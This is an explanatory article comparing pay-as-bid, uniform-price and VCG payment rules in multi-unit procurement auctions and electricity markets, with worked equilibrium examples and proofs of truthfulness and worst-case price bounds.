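# VCG and pay-as-bid payments in multi-unit auctions and double auctions: equilibrium prices, truthfulness and efficiency

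## What are the payment rules, and what is a worst-case price?

A multi-unit auction is an auction for many identical units of one good, such as megawatt-hours of electricity, treasury bills or emission permits. In a procurement auction, one buyer with a fixed demand buys such units from competing sellers. Because the units are interchangeable, the buyer can simply accept the lowest bids first until it has enough. There is much less agreement about how much to pay each chosen seller.

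Under *pay-as-bid* pricing (also called "discriminatory" or "first-price"), each accepted seller receives its own bid. Under *uniform pricing* ("pay-as-clear" in the electricity industry), every accepted seller receives the same price per unit, here the highest accepted bid. *VCG* is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. A VCG payment equals the loss that a trader's absence would cause the others, so a seller who would be expensive to replace earns a lot even if its own bid was low.

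Much of the argument over these rules concerns electricity. *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025) traces it to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when England and Wales temporarily adopted pay-as-bid in their day-ahead markets and California debated doing the same. Uniform pricing is now the standard mechanism in wholesale electricity markets, according to Europex's *Marginal Pricing Works* (2026), a defence of the rule by the power exchanges' association. But high prices keep reviving the debate. On 8 January 2025, the intraday price in Great Britain passed £1,000 per megawatt-hour, which Rottner (2026), in *Watt's better?*, puts at roughly ten times the going rate for that month. Such prices raise the question of why a wind farm should be paid that much because a gas plant asked for it.

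Officials argue that the wind farm would still collect the market-clearing price under pay-as-bid. Rottner reports that the British government considered switching to pay-as-bid but rejected it because of "the risk of tactical bidding". *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis, 2025) quotes the European Commission as saying, similarly, that producers "would simply bid at the price they expect the market to clear". Testing this prediction requires a model of how producers choose their bids.

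### A market with one buyer

Caragiannis and colleagues use about the simplest model in which the payment rules differ. One buyer needs exactly 1 unit of energy, which is divisible, so the buyer can take a sixth of a unit from one seller. Seller i can supply up to sᵢ units, and everyone knows this limit. Seller i's cost per unit is a constant cᵢ, which only seller i knows. Each seller submits a single number, its bid bᵢ, which the buyer treats as the seller's unit cost. Costs and bids are whole numbers between 0 and a price cap M.

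The buyer sorts the sellers by bid, breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered seller, and takes each seller's whole capacity in turn. The last seller needed to cover demand is the *pivotal seller*, and it usually sells only part of its capacity. Sellers further down the list sell nothing. The amount the buyer takes from seller i is xᵢ.

Demand doesn't fall as the price rises, so if the other sellers can't cover all of it, seller i can ask any price up to the cap M for the rest. Rottner notes that models combining uniform pricing with fixed demand regularly end up with the price at the cap. The "highest possible price" in such markets therefore depends partly on the cap the regulator chose.

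Rottner also lists what the model leaves out. Real electricity demand responds slightly to price, a real power company owns a fleet of plants with rising costs, and nobody knows the exact level of demand in advance. These omissions are serious for forecasting German power prices but matter less for seeing how a payment rule, by itself, changes the bids.

In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and the organiser uses a rule to decide who trades and at what prices. Pay-as-bid and uniform pricing apply directly to both sides, but VCG can require the organiser to pay sellers more than it collects from buyers.

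### The rules as formulas

In the procurement model, the price per unit that seller i receives, pᵢ, is:

- pay-as-bid: pᵢ = bᵢ
- uniform price: pᵢ = bₖ, where k is the pivotal seller
- VCG: pᵢ = (Rᵢ − Oᵢ) / xᵢ

In the VCG formula, Oᵢ is the cost, at the other sellers' bids, of the units they supply when seller i takes part. Rᵢ is the cost, at the same bids, of meeting the entire demand without seller i, with any shortfall counted at M per unit. The difference, Rᵢ − Oᵢ, is the *replacement cost* of seller i's units, found by adding up the lowest bids on the other sellers' unused capacity until those units are replaced. A seller who sells no units is paid nothing.

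Seller i's bid, bᵢ, helps determine how much it sells. Once that amount is fixed, the VCG payment does not depend on bᵢ, whereas the pay-as-bid payment is bᵢ itself. Under uniform pricing, a seller's bid affects the price only if that seller is pivotal, in which case the bid sets the price for everyone.

Under all three rules, seller i's profit is (pᵢ − cᵢ) · xᵢ. The *unit price* is the buyer's total bill per unit bought. Since demand equals 1, it equals the total bill, Σ xᵢpᵢ.

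### One market, three bills

In the four-seller example from Caragiannis and colleagues, the capacities are 1/3, 1/2, 1/4 and 2/3, and the unit costs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. We assume for now that every seller bids its cost. The buyer takes all the capacity of sellers 1 and 2, a total of 5/6, and the last 1/6 from seller 3. Seller 3 is pivotal and has 1/12 unsold, while seller 4 sells nothing.

Under pay-as-bid, the buyer pays 0 · 1/3 + 1 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/6 = 5/6. The total rises to 2 under uniform pricing, because the buyer pays seller 3's bid of 2 per unit for the whole quantity.

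VCG requires a separate calculation for each winner. Without seller 1, the buyer would have to replace 1/3 of a unit by buying the spare 1/12 from seller 3 at a price of 2 and 1/4 from seller 4 at a price of 3. That comes to 1/6 + 3/4 = 11/12, or 11/4 per unit. Replacing seller 2's half unit would take the same 1/12 from seller 3 and 5/12 from seller 4, for a total of 17/12, or 17/6 per unit. Seller 3's sixth of a unit would come entirely from seller 4, at 3 per unit. The paper mistakenly prints 1 for seller 3, but its own formula gives 3. The three payments add up to 17/6.

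| Seller | Capacity | Cost and bid | Units sold | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 11/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 17/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3 | 0 | – | – | – |
| **Unit price** | | | | **5/6** | **2** | **17/6** |

The buyer gets the same energy from the same plants in every column, at a production cost of 5/6. The columns differ only in the sellers' combined profit, which is zero under pay-as-bid, 7/6 under uniform pricing and 2 under VCG. On these figures, VCG looks much worse for the buyer, who pays more than three times as much as under pay-as-bid.

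### Why the truthful bill misleads

But nobody would submit those bids under pay-as-bid. Seller 1 has zero cost, so if it bid its cost it would be paid nothing. Suppose the other three still bid their costs. If seller 1 bids 2, it ties with seller 3, wins the tie, and sells its whole third of a unit for a profit of 2/3. If it bids 3, sellers 2 and 3 go ahead of it and it sells only 1/4 of a unit, but its profit rises to 3/4. Its best reply is therefore to bid 3.

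The others can reason in the same way. Suppose all four sellers bid 3. Sellers 1, 2 and 3 sell the same amounts as before, and the unit price is now 3. No seller gains by changing its bid. A seller that asks for more loses its whole sale, because any three sellers can cover the demand in this market. Asking for less only lowers a seller's margin. Seller 3 could sell more units at 2, but those units cost 2 each, so it would make no profit on them. This outcome matches the Commission's prediction exactly.

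Uniform pricing does not produce honest bids either. Seller 3 sets the price, and it can raise its bid from 2 to 3 without losing any sales, because it wins the tie with seller 4. The price rises to 3 for everyone, and again no seller can gain by changing its bid. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that whenever the next bid up is above the pivotal seller's cost, that seller can raise the price towards that bid and keep its sales. This conflicts with the usual argument for uniform pricing, which is that it encourages sellers to reveal their costs.

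Under VCG, sellers have no such reason to change their bids. VCG is *truthful*, meaning that reporting one's real cost is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. If sellers report their costs, the buyer still pays 17/6. So VCG, which looked the most expensive by a wide margin when bids were held fixed, is now the cheapest by 1/6. This reversal shows that ranking rules at fixed bids can be worthless, but it comes from one small market, and VCG has other equilibria here in which the buyer pays more.

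Rottner describes the same incentives for sellers who bid whole schedules, with a separate price β(x) for each successive unit x. If the market clears at price p\* and a seller supplies X units, uniform pricing pays the seller p\* · X, while pay-as-bid pays the area under the seller's own schedule, ∫₀^X β(x) dx. Under pay-as-bid, the bid on a unit affects only the revenue from that unit, and sellers add the largest mark-ups to the early units they are almost sure to sell. Under uniform pricing, a bid affects revenue only if it sets the price, but it then raises the revenue from every other unit the seller supplies, so mark-ups grow with volume.

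### Equilibrium, and which one

The stable bids above are examples of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of bidding strategies from which no single trader gains by deviating. The equilibrium is *pure* if each seller's bid is fixed. It is *mixed* if sellers draw their bids at random, each independently from its own probability distribution, and no fixed bid would give a seller a higher expected profit. Mixed equilibria matter here because pay-as-bid sometimes has no pure equilibrium. With whole-number bids and a cap, the game is finite, and a finite game always has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed.

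Caragiannis and colleagues assume that sellers find these strategies even though their costs are private. They justify this by arguing that producers bid repeatedly, see what their rivals did, and adjust. Rottner adds that power companies can observe one another's plants and use the same technologies, so they know each other's costs fairly well. But sellers who meet every day can also learn to compete less aggressively, and prices may then settle above anything a one-shot equilibrium would predict.

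Even the one-shot game usually has more than one equilibrium. In the four-seller market, uniform pricing has one equilibrium at a price of 3, with bids of 0, 1, 3 and 3, and another at 4, with bids of 0, 1, 4 and 4. In the second, seller 4 is idle and could win the sale by bidding 3, but it would gain nothing because its cost is 3. Pay-as-bid also has an equilibrium at 4, with all four sellers bidding 4. Under either rule, no equilibrium in fixed bids has a price above 4, because some idle seller could then undercut at a profit. The step from 3 to 4 comes from whole-number bids and would shrink if sellers could bid in pennies. Uniform pricing even has an equilibrium at 2, if seller 4 bids 2, below its cost of 3, knowing that it will lose the tie. The proofs in Caragiannis and colleagues exclude such below-cost bids.

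The price the buyer pays under uniform pricing in this market therefore depends on the bids. It is 2 at truthful bids, 3 in some equilibrium, and 4 in the worst pure equilibrium. People who argue about payment rules easily switch between these prices, and much of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies which one it means.

Schedule bidding makes the problem worse. Rottner, drawing on a 1989 result by the economists Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer, notes that uniform pricing then has infinitely many symmetric equilibria, so any comparison with pay-as-bid depends on which one the analyst selects. Rottner selects one because it continues to make sense however high demand might go. Caragiannis and colleagues avoid selecting one by using the *worst-case equilibrium price*, which is the highest unit price in any equilibrium, pure or mixed, of a given market under a given rule. (For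 a mixed equilibrium, this is the expected price.) This measure suits a buyer who wants a guarantee and cannot predict which equilibrium the sellers will reach. It is also pessimistic, since the sellers may never reach the worst one.

### Strong and weak dominance

Caragiannis and colleagues define two relations for comparing payment rules. Rule A *strongly dominates* rule B if, in every market, A's worst equilibrium price is no higher than B's best one. It *weakly dominates* B if A's worst equilibrium price is no higher than B's worst one in every market.

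Strong dominance is a very demanding condition. Even uniform pricing does not strongly dominate itself, because in the four-seller market its worst equilibrium price is at least 4 and it has another equilibrium at 3. So it is not too surprising that no rule strongly dominates any of the three.

Weak dominance is easier to satisfy, and pay-as-bid weakly dominates uniform pricing, but weak dominance compares only worst-case prices. Suppose that in some market rule A always yields a price of 5, while rule B yields a price anywhere from 1 to 6, depending on the equilibrium. This is consistent with A weakly dominating B, but if sellers usually settle near the bottom of B's range, the buyer would pay several times as much under A.

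## Why is truthful bidding safe under VCG, and does that bound the price?

VCG was the cheapest rule in the four-seller market only because the comparison assumed that sellers bid truthfully under it. They have good reason to do so, since a seller's bid affects only how much it sells, not the price of each unit.

### The proof

Hold the other sellers' bids fixed, whatever they are. Seller i receives Rᵢ − Oᵢ in total and spends cᵢxᵢ on production, so its profit is

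Rᵢ − (Oᵢ + cᵢxᵢ)

The first term is the cost of meeting demand without seller i, so seller i can't change it. The bracket is the cost of meeting demand with seller i, counting the other sellers at their bids and seller i at its real cost. Seller i wants the bracket to be as small as possible.

The buyer chooses the quantities that minimise Oᵢ + bᵢxᵢ. If seller i bids its cost, this sum equals the bracket, so the buyer makes the bracket as small as possible. With any other bid, the buyer minimises a different sum over the same available quantities, which can't make the bracket smaller and may make it larger. VCG is therefore truthful, and bidding one's cost is called a *dominant strategy*.

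A truthful seller also never loses money. The buyer could always take nothing from seller i, which would make the bracket equal to Rᵢ, so the smallest bracket is at most Rᵢ. Sessa, Walton and Kamgarpour (2016), in *Exploring the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets*, give essentially this proof for the reserve power that keeps a grid in balance, and note that it still works when the grid operator faces extra constraints on which plants it can accept.

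Seller 2 in the four-seller market can supply half a unit at a cost of 1 per unit. If everyone bids truthfully, it receives 17/12 and makes a profit of 11/12. If it bids 3 instead, seller 3 goes ahead of it and seller 2 sells only 5/12 of a unit. Its average price rises from 17/6 to 3, but its profit falls to 5/6. Seller 3 could have replaced the lost twelfth of a unit at a price of 2, so seller 2 had been receiving 2 per unit for energy that cost it 1. It still receives 3 per unit for the rest, so its average price rises only because it no longer sells the energy for which it was paid least.

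A seller that bids too low can instead sell energy at a loss. If seller 3, whose cost is 2, bids 0, it sells an extra twelfth of a unit. This displaces energy that seller 2 offered at 1, so seller 3 receives only 1 per unit for it, and its profit drops from 1/6 to 1/12.

### Each unit has its own price

The idea dates from Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which describes a public agency that handles all trade in a commodity. For a seller's rth unit, the agency pays the price that would have cleared the market if the seller had offered only r units. Vickrey compared this to paying each seller what a perfectly discriminating monopolist could earn from the demand its competitors leave unserved, by charging the most that buyers would pay for each successive unit. The seller gains nothing by holding back supply to raise the price, because it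 already receives the higher price on its earlier units.

The auctioneer sells Q identical units, and each bidder submits a list of bids, one per unit, from highest to lowest. The Q highest bids win. For each unit it wins, a bidder pays the rival bid that it displaces. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, a bidder wins two units, and the highest rejected bids from its rivals are 12 and 11. The bidder pays 23 for the pair, whatever its own bids were.

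Suppose three units are for sale and the highest rival bids are 9, 6 and 4. A bidder pays the rival bid that each of its units displaces, which is 4 for the first unit, 6 for the second and 9 for the third. If it values the units at 10, 7 and 5, it should want only the first two, for a profit of 6 + 1 = 7, because the third would cost more than it is worth. Bidding 10, 7 and 5 wins exactly those two units, and the bidder doesn't need to know the rival bids.

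Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, writes this out in general. Let vₗ be the bidder's value for its ℓth unit, aₗ its bid on that unit, and pₗ the (Q − ℓ + 1)th highest rival bid. Leaving ties aside, the bidder's profit is

Σ (vₗ − pₗ), summed over the units for which aₗ > pₗ

Each term is the profit from a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins a single object and pays the second-highest bid. The multi-unit problem is therefore a series of single-unit problems, each with its own price, and Vickrey's argument for a single object applies to each one. Bidding below value can only lose the bidder a unit worth buying, and bidding above value can only win a unit for more than it is worth.

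The bidding problems for the different units are linked only by the rule that bids must not rise from one unit to the next. Truthful bids satisfy this rule if each extra unit is worth less to the bidder than the last, as Zhang assumes. Zhang also shows that a bidder can find the truthful bids by adjusting them in small steps. Raising the bid on one unit from a to a + 1 changes the profit only if the displaced bid is exactly a, and then by vₗ − a. The bidder can therefore gain by raising a bid that is below the unit's value or lowering one that is above it.

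Uniform pricing doesn't decompose this way, even if every winner pays the highest rejected bid instead of the lowest accepted one. Vickrey observed that this version produces truthful bids when each bidder wants at most one unit. But if a bidder wants two units, their bid for the second may lose and set the price they pay for the first, so they have a reason to bid less than the second unit is worth to them.

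### An equilibrium at the cap

None of this puts a useful ceiling on the price across all equilibria. Caragiannis and colleagues consider a market where two sellers can each meet the whole demand at zero cost. They show that pay-as-bid, uniform pricing and VCG can all produce a price of 0 there, since both sellers may bid 0.

Now let seller A bid 0 and seller B bid the cap, M. The buyer takes everything from A. Replacing A would mean buying from B at M per unit, so under VCG the buyer pays A M per unit. Seller A has no reason to change its bid, because no seller can receive more than that. Seller B sells nothing. It could win the sale only by bidding 0 and winning the tie, but it would then receive 0 because it would be displacing a bid of 0. Neither seller gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium at the price cap. Under pay-as-bid or uniform pricing, no equilibrium in this market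 has a price above 1.

The same thing can happen in markets that look more competitive than this extreme example. In the four-seller market, seller 4 has a cost of 3 and sells nothing when everyone is truthful. If it bids M while the other three keep bidding their costs, it loses nothing, since at those bids it could only sell by accepting less than its cost. The other three have no reason to change their bids, because bidding their costs is a dominant strategy. But any energy that seller 4 would have replaced now counts at M per unit instead of 3, which raises the unit price from 17/6 to 1/3 + 5M/6, or about 84 with a cap of 100.

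In this equilibrium, the same plants produce the same quantities at the same cost, but the buyer pays more. Truthfulness only guarantees that a seller can't improve its *own* terms by misreporting, and a losing bid can still greatly improve other sellers' terms. Vickrey made a similar observation, writing that traders who are fairly sure where the price will settle may have "an indirect community of interest" in distorting the parts of their reports that lie outside that range. Each trader benefits from the others' distortions, though not from its own.

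### Why most authors set these equilibria aside

Seller B's bid of M is a strange one. Against a bid of 0 from A, it does as well as any other bid. But if A bid 5 for some reason, B would earn 5 by bidding 0 and nothing by bidding M. There is no bid A could make against which M does better than 0. In the language of game theory, bidding 0 *weakly dominates* bidding M, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. (This is a relation between two bids of one seller, unlike the weak dominance between payment rules defined earlier.)

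Nash equilibrium doesn't exclude such bids, because it only requires each bid to be a best response to the rivals' actual bids. Even a slight doubt about A's bid would give B a reason to bid 0. Most authors therefore discard weakly dominated bids, which leaves truthful bidding as the only equilibrium, and evaluate VCG at that equilibrium. Caragiannis and colleagues do the same when they calculate how much VCG can cost, although their worst-case measure is defined over every equilibrium. This favours VCG, because if the equilibrium at M were included, the two-seller market alone would show that VCG does not weakly dominate uniform pricing.

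The risk of missing a profitable sale makes the bad equilibria less likely, but does not rule them out. In a power market, a plant that is normally idle will sometimes be needed because another has broken down, and it may miss that sale if it has bid the cap. This gives it a reason to bid closer to its true cost, but the reason weakens as the chance of being needed falls. A seller that is almost certain to lose gives up almost nothing by bidding M, and it may even have an understanding with the winner. Bidders may also fail to recognise a dominant strategy. Zhang cites 1987 experiments by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which people overbid in second-price auctions.

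The price also depends on the number of idle rivals. Suppose five sellers could each meet the whole demand at zero cost. If one of them bids 0, the price is the lowest of the other four bids. The price is M only if all four bid M, and a single truthful bid among them would lower it to 0.

### The full set of equilibria in a sale

*All equilibria of the multi-unit Vickrey auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) shows that, for sales with at least three bidders, there are only two kinds of equilibrium. The result assumes that a bidder's values never rise from one unit to the next, and that each bidder knows only its own values, which could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum.

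In one kind of equilibrium, all bidders bid truthfully on every unit worth more to them than some threshold. On units worth less than that, one "high bidder" bids the threshold and everyone else bids zero. Truthful bidding is the special case in which the threshold is zero.

Suppose two units are for sale, values can go up to 100, and the threshold is 60. The high bidder values its first unit at 20 and its second at 10, while its two rivals value a first unit at 50 and 40. The high bidder bids 60 for each unit, the rivals bid zero, and the high bidder wins both units and pays nothing. To win a unit, a rival would have to displace a bid of 60 and pay that amount, which is more than the unit is worth to it. The auctioneer therefore earns nothing, and the units go to the bidder who values them least. In the four-seller market, by contrast, production was still efficient in the bad equilibrium.

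In the other kind of equilibrium, there are exactly as many bids at or above the maximum value as there are units, and all other bids are zero. The high bids can be divided among the bidders in any way. Each one wins a unit for free, and outbidding it would cost at least the maximum value. The single-object version appears in *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), where values lie between 0 and 1. One bidder always bids 1, the others always bid 0, and the first wins every auction at a price of 0. The price is therefore at the bottom of its range, rather than at the top as in the two-seller market.

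These equilibria are more robust than they look. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006), in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, the working paper behind the article, point out that no bidder would want to change its bid even after learning everyone's values. The threshold equilibria also survive the arrival of new low bidders, and even of bidders with values above the old maximum. But they fail if the high bidder might be absent, because the others could then win something by bidding their values.

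With only two bidders, there are many more equilibria. In one example from the working paper, two bidders compete for two units, and each overbids on its first unit and bids zero on its second whenever its values are low. They then each win one unit and pay nothing, without needing to communicate. A third bidder would disrupt this arrangement because it would want to bid in the gaps the other two leave.

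### What a reserve price can do

A *reserve price* is a minimum that the auctioneer sets for bids and for the price of each unit. Blume and colleagues show that any positive reserve price leaves only one equilibrium, in which bidders bid truthfully on units worth more than the reserve and don't bid on the rest. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004), by Blume and Heidhues, has the same result for a single object.

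Even a reserve of one cent can remove the bad equilibria, because they rely on someone overbidding at no risk while rivals bid zero. A bidder whose value is below the reserve stays out, since it would pay more than the unit is worth. Its rivals can then win units priced near the reserve, so they have a reason to submit serious bids there. Those bids can set the price for everyone else, which makes overbidding risky at higher levels too. Blume and colleagues call this process "contagion", and with three or more bidders it spreads until everyone bids truthfully above the reserve.

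The drawback of this remedy is that units nobody values above the reserve go unsold. The counterpart in procurement is a price ceiling below the highest cost a seller might have, which may leave the buyer short of energy. The remedy also depends on uncertainty about values. In the two-seller market, both costs are certain to be zero, so seller A runs no risk by bidding 0 under any ceiling. Halving the cap to M/2 would halve the price in the bad equilibrium but wouldn't remove the equilibrium.

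The auctioneer also cannot simply switch to a better payment formula. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of a 1979 theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström, which shows that when the possible values include zero and vary smoothly, VCG is the only rule that makes truthful reports a dominant strategy, always allocates efficiently, and has no payments to or from losers. A reserve price gets around the theorem by giving up some efficiency.

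### The bound at truthful bids

If sellers do bid their costs, the price has a clear upper limit. The units that would replace a seller's come from capacity that the buyer left unused, and none of that capacity has a lower bid than the pivotal seller's. So the average price that a winning seller receives satisfies

pivotal bid ≤ pᵢ ≤ bid on the dearest replacement unit ≤ M

If the other sellers can't fully replace seller i, the upper limit is M. In the four-seller market, the pivotal bid is 2 and the most expensive replacement costs 3, so the truthful price of 17/6 falls between them.

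The buyer therefore knows that the truthful VCG price is at most C if the sellers with costs of at most C could still cover demand after any one of them dropped out. The four-seller market meets this condition at C = 3, but only because of seller 4, which never sells anything. Without seller 4, none of the other three could be fully replaced, and the truthful unit price would be 1/3 + 5M/6, the same as when seller 4 stays and bids the cap.

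The limit also depends on being able to buy part of a seller's capacity. In the Swiss reserve market that Sessa and colleagues study, the operator must accept an offer whole or not at all. If the only replacement for a 200-megawatt plant is an 800-megawatt offer, the operator has to count the cost of all 800 megawatts. The smaller plant's VCG price per megawatt can then be four times the replacement offer's.

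## How do sellers bid under pay-as-bid, and how high can the price go?

Under pay-as-bid, unlike VCG, a seller has to bid above its cost to make any profit. Economists call this departure from one's real cost or value *bid shading*. A higher bid earns more on each unit sold, but the seller may lose units to rivals that bid lower. The best amount of shading depends on what the rivals bid, and they face the same problem.

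In the opening market, with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sellers could settle on bids of 3 because any three of them could cover the demand. When the buyer can't meet its demand without a particular seller, the bids may never settle.

### The undercutting cycle

Suppose two sellers have zero costs and can each supply 3/4 of the demand, and the price cap is 100. The lower bidder sells its full capacity. The higher bidder supplies the remaining 1/4 of the demand, even if it bids 100.

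If both sellers start at 100, seller 1 wins the tie and seller 2 sells only the remaining quarter, for 25. By bidding 99, seller 2 could sell three times as much and earn 74.25. Seller 1 then matches the bid of 99 and wins the tie again, seller 2 goes down to 98, and so on. But either seller can always bid 100 and earn 25 from the remaining quarter. Once both bids have fallen to 34, undercutting would earn seller 2 only 3/4 · 33 = 24.75, so it goes back to 100. Seller 1 can then raise its bid to 100 without losing any sales, seller 2 replies with 99, and the cycle starts again.

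Caragiannis and colleagues use this market to prove that pay-as-bid may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose the cap M is at least 5 and seller 2 bids b. Seller 1's best reply is either to bid b and win the tie, or to bid M.

- If seller 1 bids b, then 3b/4 must be at least M/4, so b is at least M/3. Seller 2 is selling 1/4 at b and would earn more at b − 1, since 3(b − 1)/4 is greater than b/4 for any b above 3/2.
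- If seller 1 bids M and b is lower, then b is at most M/3. Seller 2 is selling 3/4 at b and could sell just as much at M − 1.

In both cases seller 2 wants to change its bid, so no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium.

Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord (2004), in *Designing Electricity Auctions*, describe the same conflict for any number of sellers. Every seller whose accepted bid is below the highest accepted bid wants to raise it towards that level, and the seller who made the highest accepted bid wants to undercut the others once they get close. They note that this is essentially a Bertrand–Edgeworth game, a model of price competition between firms with limited capacity.

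With two sellers, they find that the equilibrium depends on the level of demand. When demand is low, pay-as-bid and uniform pricing have the same pure equilibrium, with the price equal to the less efficient seller's cost. When demand is above a threshold, pay-as-bid has only a mixed equilibrium, while uniform pricing has pure equilibria at the price cap. If the sellers have equal capacities and zero costs, the threshold is the capacity of one seller, so demand counts as high whenever neither seller can cover it alone, even if their combined capacity is well above it.

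### When bids do settle

Galgana and Golrezaei (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions*, prove that in a pay-as-bid sale of identical units, the winning bids in any pure equilibrium lie within one bid step of each other, so the price is almost uniform. Otherwise, a winner could bid less and still win. They also show that a pure equilibrium exists if removing any one bidder would leave the market-clearing price unchanged, up to rounding. This condition is not necessary. The opening market violates the procurement version, since removing seller 1 would raise the clearing price at truthful bids from 2 to 3, but it still has a pure equilibrium.

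Fabra and colleagues show that the single-price mixed strategies remain an equilibrium when sellers can bid several price steps, so the cycle isn't just a result of limiting each seller to one price. Genc (2007), in *Discriminatory versus Uniform-Price Electricity Auctions with Supply Function Equilibrium*, allows continuous schedules and finds a similar division. With equal and constant costs, pay-as-bid prices fall to cost when capacity limits don't bind, but no pure equilibrium exists when the market can't meet demand without some of the suppliers.

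*How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* shows that a seller choosing among continuous schedules has no best reply unless the seller prefers to sell nothing. If a schedule offers some units well below the clearing price, the seller could offer those units closer to that price, sell the same total quantity and collect more money. Any continuous schedule leaves room for another such improvement.

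The paper limits how steeply the quantity offered can rise with the price (a Lipschitz condition), which ensures that a pure equilibrium always exists. If the steepest permitted slope is K, a seller's best reply is to offer nothing below some starting price x and K · (p − x) units at each price p above it. With linear demand and quadratic costs, the outcome approaches perfect competition as K grows. This is consistent with the two-seller example, because demand in this model falls with price and sellers have rising costs instead of fixed capacities, so no seller has a leftover quarter of the market to sell at the cap.

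### Two prices for each seller

With fixed demand and fixed capacities, sellers may bid at random in the only equilibrium. A seller that doesn't know its rival's bid can't undercut it by exactly one step. The probabilities are difficult to work out in a market with many different sellers, but Caragiannis and colleagues found a way to bound the price without them.

They first ask how seller i would reply if each rival bid either its cost or one step above its cost. Seller i's *b-high* is the highest bid that is ever a best reply to such bids. A seller that can't make a profit bids its cost. They calculate these replies under uniform pricing, but a seller whose own bid sets the price earns the same under pay-as-bid.

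Next, let Gᵢ be the most that seller i can earn when all its rivals bid exactly their costs. This is a fallback profit, like the 25 in the two-seller market. The seller's *b-low* is the price at which selling its full capacity would only match that profit:

b-lowᵢ = cᵢ + Gᵢ / sᵢ, rounded up to a whole number

In the two-seller market, the top of the cycle, b-high, is 100 for both sellers. The bottom, b-low, is 25 ÷ 3/4 = 33.3, which rounds up to 34.

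The opening market shows why the definition of b-high allows for rivals bidding one step above cost. Seller 1's best reply to truthful rivals was 3, for a profit of 3/4. If seller 4 bids 4 instead of 3, seller 1 can sell the same amount at 4, so its b-high is 4. Its b-low is the profit of 3/4 divided by its capacity of 1/3, which gives 9/4 and rounds up to 3. Sellers 2 and 3 also have a b-high of 4 and a b-low of 3.

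The bounds use only the core sellers, those that would sell something if everyone bid their costs (here sellers 1, 2 and 3). H is the largest b-high among them, and L is the largest b-low. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that in every pay-as-bid equilibrium, pure or mixed, the buyer pays between L − 1 and H for each unit. The equilibrium price in the opening market therefore can't exceed 4, even if sellers randomize their bids.

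### The proof of the bounds

The lower bound starts from the fallback profit. When rivals raise their bids, a seller that keeps its own bid fixed sells at least as much as before. So if no rival bids below cost, seller i can earn at least Gᵢ by bidding as if its rivals were truthful, and its equilibrium profit can't be lower.

Seller i never bids below its b-low, since even selling its whole capacity there would earn less than Gᵢ. The seller with the largest b-low always bids at least L. Its rivals with costs below L can't cover the demand alone, because this seller could still sell something at a higher price if they all bid their costs. Any of those rivals can therefore bid L − 1 and be certain of selling its whole capacity, so bidding less would only reduce its revenue. Sellers with costs of L or more don't bid below L, so the buyer never pays less than L − 1 per unit.

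The upper bound comes from the highest bid, t, that any core seller ever makes. If several sellers sometimes bid t, consider the one that loses ties to the others. When it bids t, all the other core sellers are ahead of it. Any seller outside the core with a cost below t − 1 is also ahead of it, because the core sellers can cover the demand alone, so that seller would never sell anything by bidding t or more.

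The seller bidding t therefore gets the same share as if its cheaper rivals had all bid their costs. Its profit at t can't exceed the fallback profit Gᵢ, which is by definition the most it can earn against rivals who bid their costs. Its profit also can't be less than Gᵢ, because the seller would then switch to a better bid. So t is a best reply to truthful rivals, and is no higher than the seller's b-high.

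A seller outside the core with a cost of exactly t − 1 may bid its cost and come first, or bid higher and come second. The definition of b-high covers both possibilities because it lets rivals bid one step above cost. Sellers outside the core can't sell above H either, because the core sellers already cover the demand at that price.

### Why uniform pricing can be worse

Uniform pricing always has a pure equilibrium with a price of at least H. In one such equilibrium, the seller with the largest b-high bids H, and everyone else bids cost, or one step above cost where the definition of b-high requires it. The high bidder sells the leftover share and sets the price for everyone.

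No seller wants to change its bid:

- The high bidder is already making its best reply.
- Any other core seller j sells its full capacity at H. Bidding less wouldn't change the price. If it bid above H, it would set the price itself and earn at most (b-highⱼ − cⱼ) · sⱼ, which is no more than the (H − cⱼ) · sⱼ it already earns.
- Any seller outside the core with a cost below H also sells everything at H, and would sell nothing at a higher bid. One with a cost of H or more could only sell at or below cost.

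In the two-seller market, this means one seller bids 100 and the other bids 0. These bids aren't stable under pay-as-bid, because the low bidder would be paid nothing and would raise its bid. Under uniform pricing, the low bidder receives 100 per unit, so it has no reason to change its bid. Its low bid also means the high bidder can't gain by undercutting it. Paying low bidders the market price is supposed to encourage honest bids from cheap plants, but here it also helps sustain a very high price.

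Pay-as-bid costs at most H, and the worst equilibrium under uniform pricing costs at least H, so pay-as-bid weakly dominates uniform pricing. This holds in every market that fits the model, regardless of how many sellers there are or how much their costs and capacities differ.

The result doesn't extend to the best equilibria. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with three sellers whose capacities are 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. The first two have zero costs, the third has a positive cost, and the price cap is three times that cost. If the third seller's cost is 300, the cap is 900, and uniform pricing has an equilibrium at 300, with bids of 300, 0 and 300. Under pay-as-bid, seller 2 can always bid 900 and earn 225 from the leftover quarter, so it never bids below 300. Seller 1 can therefore bid 299 and be sure of earning 149.5. These profits total 374.5, so the buyer pays at least that much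 in every pay-as-bid equilibrium. Uniform pricing also has an equilibrium at 900 in this market.

### When pay-as-bid is strictly cheaper

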